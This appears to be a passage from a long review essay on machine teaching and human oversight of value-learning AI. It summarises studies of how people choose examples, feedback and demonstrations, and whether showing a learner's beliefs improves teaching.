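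How the overseer can reply also matters. In the spending example, a manager who could only say "wrong" to each proposed cut-off might have to say it 999 times, while two counterexamples could be enough. A display with a thumbs-down button is therefore much less useful than one that lets the overseer point to a case the assistant gets wrong.

Users who flag a response often identify a bad case without supplying the right answer. With only two possible answers, the learner can infer the right one, so this makes no difference. With k possible answers, Braverman and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds can grow by a factor of about k log k. Their results assume that the choice of counterexamples is symmetric, meaning that swapping the learner's hypothesis with the truth wouldn't change which cases come up. This assumption holds when counterexamples are random, but not when a manager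 complains only about things the assistant wrongly included.

### Teachers who don't know the learner

So far the teacher has known which hypotheses the learner considers. Suppose the assistant also considers rules about which department spent the money. If the manager's two examples are a $599 marketing purchase that is left out and a $600 engineering purchase that is listed, the assistant could conclude that the manager wants to see engineering's purchases. The teachers in Aboody and colleagues' experiment ran into the same problem when their learners wondered whether the letters on the blocks had to spell a word.

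*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) proves that a teacher who doesn't know the learner's hypothesis class and doesn't interact with the learner can do no better than give random examples. With interaction, the teacher can efficiently find a set of examples nearly as good as the best possible one. This is the strongest theoretical argument for a display. A manager who sees that the assistant is listing engineering's purchases can immediately give it the example of a $700 purchase by marketing.

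A teacher can also teach without a full view of the learner's hypothesis. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) considers a teacher and a learner that describe examples with different features, so the teacher can't directly observe what the learner has learned. Instead, the teacher gives the learner exams and estimates its state from the answers. The paper proves that the learner then converges faster than it would by ordinary training. In the terms used here, each exam answer is a display in the form of a predicted choice.

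Some gaps in the teacher's knowledge do more damage than others. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020), the learner gives each hypothesis a starting score and multiplies it by 1 − η every time an example contradicts the hypothesis. The learning rate η is at most 1, and at η = 1 a single contradiction reduces the score to zero. The teacher stops when, by its own calculation, the learner's error has fallen to ε.

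Suppose the teacher is wrong about the starting scores, with estimates that are up to a fraction δ₁ too low or δ₂ too high. Devidze and colleagues prove that the learner's final error is then at most

ε × (1 + δ₂) ÷ (1 − δ₁)

If every estimate is within 20% of the truth, this bound is 1.5ε, so a teacher aiming for an error of 2% gets at most 3%. No such guarantee holds for mistakes about the learning rate η, and in some problems they leave the learner wrong at least half the time. A teacher who believes η is 0.9 expects three contradictions to cut a wrong hypothesis's score to a thousandth of its starting value. If η is really 0.5, the score falls only to an eighth.

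These results seem to show that overseers can teach without seeing the learner's initial beliefs only if their guess about those beliefs is not too far off. When the guess is badly wrong, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. If the manager thinks an assistant puts 0.8 on completeness and 0.1 on brevity when it actually puts 0.1 on completeness and 0.8 on brevity, δ₁ is 0.875 and δ₂ is 7, so the bound is 64ε.

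Devidze and colleagues found in experiments that the main problem with misjudging the learning rate was that the teacher stopped at the wrong time. They suggest measuring the learner's progress during teaching to decide when to stop. A display could provide that measurement.

### The fewest demonstrations that pin down a reward

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to reward learning. They ask how few demonstrations a teacher can give for the learner to still identify the reward function.

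Suppose a robot knows that each step on pavement costs 1 and has to learn the cost g of a step on grass. A person crosses three steps of grass instead of walking five steps of pavement, so 3g is at most 5. Elsewhere, the person walks four steps of pavement to avoid three steps of grass, so 3g is at least 4. The two demonstrations place g between 1.33 and 1.67, much as $599 and $600 bracketed the cut-off.

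Demonstrations can narrow this range to a single number only if the robot's world contains routes that distinguish the remaining values. Without such routes, every remaining value of g leads to the same behaviour, so the robot doesn't need a more precise estimate. The teacher therefore needs to rule out only the reward functions that would make the robot act differently.

One long walk can provide several inequalities, for example about grass, gravel and mud. The shortest list of demonstrations is therefore the smallest set of walks that together rule out all the wrong reward functions. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest teaching sequence is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Always picking the example that rules out the most remaining hypotheses produces a sequence at most a logarithmic factor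 longer than the shortest.

Here too, the best demonstrations don't depend on what the robot believed beforehand, if it treats every demonstration as proof that the person chose the optimal route.

### Where human overseers break the assumptions

These results mostly assume that the teacher's labels are correct, that the teacher knows the target, and that the learner's hypothesis space contains it. With human overseers, at least one of these assumptions is often false.

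If the manager accidentally labels $600 "leave out", a learner that keeps only consistent hypotheses permanently discards the correct cut-off. People are also most likely to make mistakes on examples near a boundary. For instance, if the true cost of grass is 1.5, the better route in each demonstration above costs only 0.5 less. Under the choice rule from the first section with β = 1, a person takes the better route 62% of the time in each demonstration, and gets both right less than 40% of the time.

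A learner can protect itself by treating labels as fallible, but its starting belief then matters again. Suppose the assistant assumes that one label in ten is wrong. It is 99% sure that the cut-off is $50 and spreads the rest of its belief evenly over the other 999 amounts. The manager has time for ten lessons, each either "leave out $599" or "list $600". Giving each lesson five times raises the assistant's belief in $600, the correct cut-off, to 0.37. A manager who can see the assistant's belief would give "leave out $599" six times and "list $600" four times, which raises it to 0.80. If the assistant had been just as sure of $900, the reverse split would be best. The display saved no lessons when labels were certain, but here it more than doubles the assistant's final belief in the correct cut-off.

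The manager may also not know that the cut-off is $600. People often discover what they want by judging particular cases, and the manager would need to judge about ten to find the cut-off. The assistant could have asked about the same ten cases, so teaching it with two examples would no longer save the manager any judgments.

Finally, the manager might want every hiring decision listed, whatever its cost. No cut-off fits both "list a $200 hiring decision" and "leave out a $599 purchase". The assistant would have either no hypotheses left or, if it allowed for errors, a compromise that is wrong in many cases. More lessons can't fix this, just as they couldn't for the earlier assistant that considered only A and B, but a display could reveal it.

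### The examples people choose

Even when people know the target, they rarely choose the examples that theory recommends. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants first arranged photos of objects along a ruler, from hardest to easiest to pick up, and labelled each one. They then showed the robot as few photos as they felt necessary. The robot followed their movements with its gaze, and they didn't know that it learned nothing.

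This is the cut-off problem again, so the two photos on either side of the boundary would have been enough, but the average participant showed about eight. Nobody started at the boundary. Twenty people began with the object they considered easiest to pick up, six with the hardest and five with another object away from the boundary. When asked why they hadn't started at the boundary, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

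Khan and colleagues show that this can be sensible if the learner might be paying attention to the wrong feature. Two photos also differ in colour, size and many other ways, and a rule based on any of these differences could explain the labels. Their model gives each object d features between 0 and 1. Only one feature matters, with the boundary at 0.5, and the learner picks at random among the single-feature rules that fit the examples. If c is the total difference between two examples on the irrelevant features, the best pair has values a and 1 − a on the relevant one, where

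a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) ÷ 2

With ten features, c averages 3, which gives a pair at about 0.94 and 0.06. This pair lowers the learner's expected error to 44%. A pair at the boundary leaves it at 50%, no better than guessing, because almost every rule that still fits uses an irrelevant feature. As more examples rule out those features, the best pairs move towards the boundary. With only one feature, c is 0 and the boundary pair is best from the start.

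People may therefore choose extreme examples because they don't know what the learner is attending to. If so, a display showing that the learner had already found the right feature should encourage them to move to examples near the boundary sooner. The experiment didn't include such a display.

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014), people could find out what the learner knew, but most still taught it poorly. Participants taught a virtual robot to recognise a kind of cartoon face. An angry face, for example, had a particular brow shape and a downturned mouth, and up to 14 other features didn't matter. Four examples are enough to teach this: two angry faces that differ in every irrelevant feature, and two faces that each lack either the brow shape or the downturned mouth.

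Of 80 people without instructions on how to teach, only 17 ever gave a set of examples that identified the target, and only one did so with the fewest possible. Another 80 received step-by-step instructions based on the best sequence. Of these, 41 gave examples that identified the target, and 17 used the fewest possible. After that minimum number of examples, the robot classified 82% of faces correctly when its teacher had instructions and 39% when its teacher had none.

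All participants could test the robot on any face, and it answered "Not sure" whenever the remaining hypotheses disagreed. Sixteen of the 80 people without instructions mentioned using these tests, and some gave an example only when the robot was unsure. Cakmak and Thomaz think testing can help people better understand what the learner knows, but it took a lot of time. Since both groups could test the robot, the difference between them came from knowing how to choose examples. Looser advice, such as to show faces that are almost angry, also helped, but less than the full instructions.

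Even with instructions, many people found it hard to change one feature at a time and remember which ones they had already covered. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the person give the two very different angry faces and the robot then ask about the remaining features one by one. This would still take the minimum number of examples, and the person wouldn't need to keep track of what the robot had learned.

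## Whether people fit their teaching to what a learner believes

People can teach well without paying attention to the learner. For example, a manager who gives every new assistant lessons x and y rules out both wrong answers without checking what each assistant already believes. Showing the estimate improves the choice of lessons only if people adapt to it and can't already tell what the learner believes. Good evidence shows that people choose helpful examples for learners in general, but the evidence that they keep track of a particular learner's beliefs is thinner and more mixed.

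### A teacher and a learner who anticipate each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, proposed a model of teaching that later research often builds on. Write T(d | h) for the probability that a teacher who knows the true hypothesis h picks example d, and L(h | d) for the learner's belief in h after seeing d. The teacher's rule is

T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)ᵅ

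At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit h. As α grows, the teacher picks the best example more often. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so if one example would produce twice as much belief in h as another, the teacher is twice as likely to choose it.

The learner knows that the teacher is trying to help, and updates with Bayes' theorem:

L(h | d) = T(d | h) × P(h) ÷ [the sum of T(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′]

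Each formula depends on the other. To solve them together, Shafto and colleagues start with a learner who assumes that the examples are random. They work out what a teacher would show that learner, then what a learner would infer from that teacher, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Other starting points can lead to other solutions. The pedagogic learner in the meeting notes example went through one round of this reasoning.

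In a small example in the paper's appendix, the target is an unbroken stretch of a strip, which can be pictured as three squares. The six possible targets are the three single squares, the two pairs of neighbouring squares, and the whole strip. The teacher labels two squares as inside or outside the target. If the target is the whole strip, the first round goes as follows.

| Example | Targets that fit | Literal learner's belief in the whole strip | Chance that the teacher picks it |
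|---|---|---|---|
| Left and middle inside | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Left and right inside | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Middle and right inside | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the example is "left inside, right outside", the target could be the left square alone or the left and middle squares, and a literal learner gives each a probability of 0.5. But a teacher who meant the left square alone had two other examples that fit only that target, and would pick this one only 20% of the time. A teacher who meant the left and middle squares had only ambiguous examples, and would pick this one 33% of the time. The pedagogic learner therefore gives the left and middle squares a probability of 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.20), or about 0.63. With further rounds, this probability approaches 1.

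The teacher in this model doesn't need to observe the learner, because both have the same hypotheses and prior and can do the whole calculation in advance. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that always choosing the single best example is ideal only for a teacher who knows exactly how the learner thinks. Setting α to 1 makes the teacher more robust to mistakes about the learner, because the teacher also uses examples that are good but not the best. By the same reasoning, a teacher who could see the learner's belief would have less need to hedge.

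### The rectangle game

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students. In their rectangle game, a teacher sees a rectangle on a board and clicks on points to show whether they are inside or outside it. The learner sees only the labelled points and must draw the rectangle. A learner needs six points to be certain of the rectangle, according to Goldman and Kearns's formula, but a learner who trusts the teacher can make a good guess from two points in opposite corners.

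Eighteen of the students taught. After adjustment for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners and 97% of their outside points were in the band closest to the rectangle. Students who believed a teacher had picked two inside points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not tend to do this. When one point was inside and the other outside, only the students who had already taken a turn as teacher inferred what the model predicted. Even people may therefore need some practice at pedagogic learning.

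The model also did well with other kinds of concept. In one experiment, 28 students picked three lines from a set of 27 to convey how the lengths varied. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, whereas random choices would mostly have been medium lines. In another, 30 students taught how three variables affected each other by choosing which two to switch on. For each of the three causal structures, the correlation between their choices and the model's predictions was at least 0.94.

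These results seem to conflict with those of Khan and colleagues, whose teachers avoided the boundary. But a learner in the rectangle game knows that the answer is a rectangle, while Khan and colleagues' robot might have been attending to colour or size. Teachers also avoided the boundary in a similar experiment by Avrahami and colleagues. Shafto and colleagues discuss that experiment, and their own model avoided the boundary too once they allowed for learners who can't reliably see small differences. People may be choosing sensibly in both cases, given the mistakes they expect a newcomer to make.

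However, the rectangle game had no learner present, so the teachers had no changing beliefs to follow. A manager who always opened with lessons x and y would do just as well on such a test.

### Showing and doing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to demonstrations. Each example is a whole route, and each hypothesis is a reward function. The modeled teacher chooses each route with probability proportional to how strongly it would lead a literal learner to the true reward.

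In the first of two experiments, 59 people moved through a grid towards a reward at one of three marked places. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group earned a bonus that depended on a partner, who would see their moves but didn't know where the reward was. For two of the places, people could choose between a route that pointed clearly to the reward and one that at first could also have led somewhere else. Out of three attempts at each place, people with a partner took the clearer route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for people on their own. They did so even though the last step of either route would have shown the partner where the reward was.

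The second experiment, with safe and dangerous coloured tiles, produced the demonstrations that Milli and Dragan later reanalysed. People who were teaching returned an average of 1.38 times to squares they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for those who were not. Walking back and forth over a purple tile is pointless for someone who only wants to reach the goal, but it shows an observer that purple is safe. The two groups won about the same number of points.

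Ho and colleagues also gave the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that did not account for teaching. The algorithm's estimates were closer to the true rewards when people were teaching. In Milli and Dragan's terms, a literal learner benefited from a pedagogic teacher. An overseer can therefore help an ordinary learner by trying to teach it, even without seeing its current estimate of their values.

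The researchers had told these teachers what the partner didn't know, and that didn't change during the teaching. The experiments show that people adapt to an audience that knows nothing about the reward, but not whether they would adapt differently to one that wrongly believed purple was dangerous.

### Praise as a message

Teachers can also misjudge how a learner interprets feedback, even if they know what they want to convey. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), asked people to train virtual dogs. The dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid and should walk up two squares and then right two squares to a house, avoiding a garden that fills the other four squares. After each step, the trainer can give the dog anything from an electric shock to a few treats.

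Suppose the trainer gives +1 for each correct step, including a step out of the garden, and −1 for each wrong one. Walking straight home earns the dog 4. But the dog could also go up, up and right, then down twice through the garden and left, back to the start. It would earn 3 on the path, lose 2 in the garden and earn 1 for leaving it, for a total of 2. A standard reinforcement learner tries to collect as much reward as possible, so it has reason to repeat the loop before going home, or never to go home.

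A learner that treats the same numbers as messages doesn't have this problem. It takes praise to mean that a step was right and scolding to mean that it was wrong, and works out which behaviour the trainer wants. Once it has worked that out, it has no reason to collect more praise.

In the first experiment, people gave feedback on every possible step, each taken by a different dog. The researchers also asked them which combinations of rewards and punishments they thought a dog would like. Judging by those answers, 36 of the 39 people had created at least one loop that a dog would gain from repeating. Many rewarded the dog for being anywhere on the path, even when it was walking away from the house.

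People also failed to correct the problem when they could watch it happen. In three further experiments, each with 180 participants, people spent ten simulated days training a learner that responded to their feedback. A third had a learner that took feedback as a message, and the rest had one that tried to maximise it. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but they were significantly more likely to get the first kind to go home. The second kind often went back and forth to collect more praise.

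Rewarding only arrival home and punishing mistakes would have worked, since simulated trainers that did this taught every kind of learner. But people gave no less reward for steps along the path when the learner was exploiting those rewards. In one experiment, they gave slightly more to the learners that were better at exploiting them.

These people could see the learner's behaviour but didn't adapt to how it learned. Seeing its value estimate might not have helped them either, because they misunderstood what a reward meant to the learner. The problem was easier to solve by changing the learner, which supports Milli and Dragan's warning that a designer needs an accurate model of people.

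### Feedback that changes as the learner improves

People do respond to some of what they can see. MacGlashan and colleagues, whose work on policy-dependent feedback appears in the first section, also used a virtual dog. They told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing the green squares, and showed an example of that behaviour. The dog behaved as described for two rounds, but in the third, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

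Trainers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. On average, they gave the first step of the third round +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The difference between the last two was not significant. The trainers had the same objective in every case, so their feedback also depended on the dog's earlier behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

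A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose three ways of writing the meeting notes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points to the manager. The middle one has an advantage of about +1 when the assistant almost always uses the worst, and about −1 once it almost always uses the best. Rewarding a step and later punishing it can therefore be a good way to teach.

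Trainers' feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly. A dog that already takes the longer route does no better or worse than usual by taking it again, so its advantage is zero, but trainers gave it −18.3. They seem to have compared the dog partly with its past behaviour and partly with what they wanted from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a 2019 follow-up that extended the method to deep networks, describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to the behaviour the trainer wants.

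Once the assistant has learned the best way to write the notes, that way no longer has any advantage over what the assistant already does, so a trainer of this kind stops praising it. An algorithm that treats praise as a fixed rating may then score the notes as worse than before. MacGlashan and colleagues give an example in which a robot trained with such an algorithm could unlearn correct behavior. The trainers in Ho and colleagues' work also praised a dog's correct steps less as it improved, although they didn't stop altogether.

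To give exact feedback of this kind, trainers would need to "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it. In practice, trainers estimate the learner's usual behaviour from its actions. Showing them what it currently believes about their values could make that estimate more accurate, and would probably make their feedback depend even more on the learner's current state.

The learner might therefore need to know what the teacher has seen. Ho and colleagues describe research by Meyer and others in which people took praise as a good sign if they thought the teacher didn't know their ability, but as a bad sign if they thought the teacher did. By analogy, an assistant may have to interpret "well done" differently depending on whether the manager has looked at its estimate.

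### Told the learner's state, or left to work it out

The feedback experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues shows how people use information about a learner, but not whether they would have found that information themselves, because the researchers told every trainer how good the dog was and then showed them. Yuan and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, since the students could see the learner's estimate throughout.

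In another of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 37 people each trained one dog for eight simulated days and had to judge its progress from its behaviour alone. After each day, they rated the dog's ability and how much it had improved since the day before. On average, their ratings of ability had a correlation of 0.95 with the dog's true ability, measured by how often it deliberately chose the best step. For improvement, the correlation was only 0.44. A repeat with 41 people gave similar correlations of 0.93 and 0.49.

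People therefore tracked performance very well without a display, but they tracked improvement much less well. A teacher needs to know about improvement to tell whether the last lesson worked. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may need more observations to judge improvement. Judging it also means comparing two estimates of performance, so an error in either one affects the result.

The trainers also had trouble judging their own influence. The researchers had programmed the dog's progress in advance, so no feedback affected it. Yet all 37 people in the first version rated their training above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and none said the dog was completely unresponsive. Someone who sees a learner improve can easily attribute the improvement to the wrong lesson.

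Two learners can also be equally able but believe different things. The two assistants with opposite leanings were equally far from the manager's true objective but needed different lessons. Watching an assistant write notes may reveal which way it leans, but only if the two mistakes would lead to different notes for those meetings.

Direct evidence about beliefs is mixed. Brain scans by Vélez and colleagues suggest that teachers represent what a learner believes, but not that this representation is accurate enough to choose the right lesson. Teachers in the 2024 study of adaptive teaching had feedback from their learners, while those in Aboody and colleagues' experiment had none and misjudged which rules their learners were considering.

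Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what someone else thinks. Aboody and colleagues' results fit this description, since the teachers overlooked rules they knew to be wrong. But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The teachers may have overlooked those rules because they were hard to think of, even for someone who didn't know the answer.

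The same mistake is easy to make when teaching values. Suppose it never occurs to the manager that anyone could want completeness regardless of length. The manager then imagines an assistant choosing only between "brevity only" and "both", and expects lesson x to raise its belief in "both" from 0.50 to 0.90. In fact the assistant also considers "completeness only", so its belief in "both" rises only from 0.33 to 0.47. The manager might stop teaching there, thinking the assistant has almost certainly understood. A display naming the assistant's two remaining candidates would correct this, but the manager's own reflection might not, because the manager has never considered "completeness only".

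### From human learners to machines

Some teaching habits transfer to machines without special effort. People who know that someone will learn from them choose more revealing examples, and Ho and colleagues found that an ordinary algorithm learns more from these examples. The way people teach also doesn't seem to depend much on the kind of learner they imagine. When Ho and colleagues replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy, people gave rewards in the same way, with the same unintended loops.

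Other habits help only if the learner is built to use them. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who taught patterns in text by giving examples that did or didn't match. Their examples came in clusters, and the order carried information. A teacher might give a matching string and then change one character to show what breaks the match. An algorithm that shuffles its examples and treats each one as independent loses that information. The paper argues that these clusters can make learning much easier, and demonstrates a way to add reasoning about them to an existing algorithm.

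A demonstration can have the same problem. In a paper on communicative demonstration, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerated movements carry special meaning only if the observer understands that the actor intends to convey something. A robot without that understanding could mistake a deliberate pause for hesitation.

Human teachers can also usually assume that a learner notices roughly the same things as they do. This assumption is riskier with a machine, which may represent the world using features the teacher doesn't know about. *Show or Tell?* (2020) tested such differences in a cooperative game between people. When teacher and learner perceived different things, teaching through language suffered more than teaching through demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. A manager who tells the assistant to "keep the important parts"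 relies on both of them seeing the same parts as important. Showing the assistant an example of good notes relies less on this, but leaves more for it to infer.

The largest difference may be in what the overseer gets to choose. In nearly all of these experiments, teachers picked their own examples or routes, so they could use what they knew about the learner. In RLHF, the system usually picks the pair of answers and the overseer only says which is better. An overseer who sees that the learner undervalues brevity can't look for a pair that would show the value of brevity more clearly. They can act on the information only by changing their judgment, for example by choosing a short reply that is slightly worse. Showing overseers the AI's estimate would improve the lessons in such a system only if they could also choose or write the comparisons.

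## Experiments in which learners showed what they had inferred

Most direct tests let people choose what to teach, because then they can at least act on what a display shows them. Sena and Howard's map of the learner's successes and failures improved teaching, but it relied on a definition of success that a system learning someone's values doesn't have. Other researchers have shown people information that such a system could produce, including a predicted choice, its level of uncertainty, the reasons for a proposal or a summary of its belief. Whether this helped depended on what the display contained and on what was wrong with the learner.

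### A guess before every lesson

Huang and colleagues tested the idea online with 87 people and a virtual learner before trying it with a robot that looked towards the bin where it expected the next object to go. In the online experiment, two rings of objects surrounded three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Participants studied these rules, then taught them by choosing as few objects as they could to demonstrate. When the learner showed its predictions, its figure moved to the bin it expected before the object went to the correct one.

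Each participant taught one of three learners. The first gave equal weight to 1,024 possible rules, the second started with a strong bias towards putting everything in the nearest bin, and the third had no information about shape, so it could never learn the outer-ring rule.

| Learner | What it learned with the display | Teachers' estimates of what it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all rules | No difference | More accurate for both rules |
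| Biased towards the nearest bin | More | No significant change reported |
| No information about shape | Less | More accurate for the outer-ring rule |

The biased learner resembles the two meeting-notes assistants with opposite leanings. People saw it guess wrong on objects from the outer ring and demonstrated more of those objects. The unbiased learner had no leaning to correct, so ordinary examples taught it just as well. The display still made people more confident that it had learned both rules, and they were right.

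With the learner that couldn't use shape, people also demonstrated more outer-ring objects and gave more lessons in total before realising that the task was impossible. Those lessons probably made things worse because the learner could explain them only by features unrelated to the rule. The display did help people discover the gap in the learner's hypothesis space, but only after this extra teaching.

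Learning improved only with the biased learner, and teachers' estimates of that learner's knowledge did not become significantly more accurate. Richter and colleagues' participants likewise taught better without feeling that they understood their robot better. A teacher who sees one wrong guess can respond to it without forming an accurate picture of everything the learner believes.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether showing the learner's confidence helped. For some people who taught the biased learner, the figure moved faster when its prediction was more confident, and for others it always moved at the same speed. The difference in display had no significant effect on what the learner learned, which objects people demonstrated or how many. People who saw the constant speed tended to overestimate how well the learner knew the outer-ring rule, but they found it easier to decide when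 to stop and were happier to teach the learner again.

Everyone in the experiment taught without the display first and with it second, so practice might have improved the second round. The researchers chose this order because people who saw the display first might have learned from it how the learner worked, and remembered that when they taught without it. Practice can't easily explain the whole pattern, since everyone had the same practice, but one learner learned better in the second round and another learned worse.

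In the follow-up with a real robot, 17 students taught a learner with the same bias towards the nearest bin. The researchers didn't explain the robot's gaze, and only nine students worked out that it showed a prediction. Others thought that the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or mistook its glance at the bin in front for a nod. The robot learned more from those nine when it used the gaze, but not from the other eight. All 17 had the same practice, which is some evidence that practice didn't cause the improvement, although the nine may simply have been more attentive teachers.

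The eight participants who misread the gaze still said it helped them tell what the robot had learned and when to stop teaching. A display can therefore make overseers more confident without making them better teachers. Almost nobody noticed that the robot turned its head faster when its confidence was higher.

### You get what you measure

*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) tested a display that showed a program's uncertainty but not its predictions. In the experiment, 51 people trained a program to play Tetris by pressing one key for praise and another for criticism. The program learned to predict the trainer's judgement of each possible move, and always made the move it predicted the trainer would judge best. Sixteen trainers saw only the game. Another 19 also saw a bar for the program's uncertainty about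 its current move, and the other 16 saw the game and a bar for the number of lines the program had cleared in each game. All the trainers could train as often as they liked for a week.

Trainers with the uncertainty bar gave 3.9 times as much feedback as those without a bar, and trainers with the performance bar gave 1.7 times as much. Both differences were significant. After training, the programs cleared an average of 645 lines per game in the uncertainty group and 1,242 in the performance group, compared with 927 in the group without a bar. Neither average differed significantly from 927, so chance could explain the differences.

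Li and colleagues explain the results with the maxim "you get what you measure," meaning that people try to improve whatever number they see and pay less attention to other goals. The uncertainty bar showed how different the current board was from the three most similar boards on which the program had received feedback. Any feedback, right or wrong, shortened the bar, so a trainer with no opinion about a move could shorten it by pressing either key.

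To test this explanation, the researchers took the control group's feedback and added random praise or criticism to some of the moves that had received none. When they did this for a quarter of those moves, the resulting programs had about the same average uncertainty and final score as those trained with the uncertainty bar. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Later in training, adding feedback to half of those moves gave a closer match than adding it to a quarter. Trainers may have pressed keys more carelessly once the program had stopped improving.

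The researchers had chosen a simple measure to attract a lot of feedback, but a proper Bayesian measure can also give bad answers high scores. After lesson x, the assistant in the meeting notes example puts 0.47 on "completeness only" (B) and 0.47 on "both" (C). The manager then judges a pair like the one in lesson y. If the manager correctly picks the short summary, the assistant's belief in C rises to 0.82. If the manager picks the long version by mistake, its belief in B rises to 0.89. A bar showing only the assistant's certainty would therefore make the mistake look like the better lesson. If the bar also named the objective the assistant favoured, the manager would see the mistake immediately.

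The performance bar avoided this problem because it showed the score that trainers wanted to raise. An assistant learning the manager's values could calculate such a score only from its own estimate of those values, so the score could be high even if the estimate were wrong.

In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), a learner used gaze to show what it was about to do. Published accounts agree that this improved people's teaching but conflict on whether it improved learning. Huang and colleagues describe people giving more informative rewards, which sped up learning. Li and colleagues describe people giving less redundant guidance, with no further improvement in learning.

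### Naming the uncertain feature

An uncertainty display can also show people what the learner is uncertain about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested this with 12 people and a robot arm that carried a mug across a table. Participants had four goals: keep the mug upright, keep it close to the table, stay away from the laptop, and stay away from people. The robot had already learned from demonstrations that neglected one of these goals.

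Participants then guided the arm through three more demonstrations for each task. Beforehand, they received no guidance, watched the arm do what it had learned so far, or heard which feature the robot was uncertain about, such as its distance from the laptop. Everyone tried all three conditions, in different orders.

The researchers scored the robot's behaviour by the true objective, on a scale from the worst available movement to the best. New demonstrations improved the score by about 2% of this range when the robot named the uncertain feature, and lowered it by about 2% when people had no guidance or had watched the arm. After watching the arm, people often misidentified the goal it had neglected. Even so, five of the 12 participants preferred watching the arm, as many as preferred hearing the feature named. One participant liked being able to make a small change to an existing movement.

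The improvement depended on how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. In the choice rule from the first section, a single number β measures how reliably people pursue their objective. Merker and colleagues use a separate β for each feature, so that

P(demonstration | θ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ₁ measures the first feature over the whole demonstration, θ₁ is how much the person values it, and β₁ is how carefully they attended to it. If β₁ is close to zero, the demonstration gives the robot almost no evidence about θ₁. For the original demonstrations, the robot used a low β for the neglected feature and a high one for the others. For demonstrations given after a feature was named, it used a high β for that feature and a low one for the rest.

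Without this weighting, demonstrations from people who had heard the feature named lowered the score by about 2%, as the other demonstrations did. When the researchers applied the weighting to demonstrations from all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the robot accounting for what it had asked people to focus on. People did attend more to the named feature and let the others vary more, but a learner that ignored the display's effect on them would have gained nothing from this.

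A learner that relies on people following its display has the same weakness as the pedagogic learners in Milli and Dragan's ranking. The robot in this study also always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen which feature the original demonstrations would neglect. In practice, the robot would have to infer the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues do this by looking for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if people were attending to them. If the robot picked the wrong feature, it would give too much weight to movements that people hadn't thought about.

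### Reasons for a proposal

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested longer explanations in a game where a human commander guided three robot scouts across an unfamiliar map. The researchers gave each commander percentages for how much four goals mattered: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The scouts couldn't see these percentages and started by assuming 25% for each goal. In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the commander accepted or rejected it.

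The 135 participants formed three equal groups. The first saw only the proposals. The second also saw a brief reason for each, for instance that a route was among the best 1% for saving time. The third saw all of this and a fuller explanation, including what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimate of the commander's values was changing.

The researchers used Kendall's τ to compare the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the commander's. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs of goals that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

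| What commanders saw | Agreement (τ) | Pairs in the right order | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 60% | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | 70% | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 75% | 32.3 minutes |

The advantage of explanations appeared within the first quarter of the game and lasted until the end. Full explanations did not improve the scouts' learning significantly more than brief ones, although they took people about ten minutes longer. But they did improve people's understanding, as participants with full explanations were the most accurate when using sliders to estimate what the scouts currently believed.

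Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy with the map to use the extra detail. They also point out that each round's three accept-or-reject decisions allow only eight possible replies, so people could often find the best one even with a limited understanding of the scouts. The same applies to a manager who can only choose between two sets of notes.

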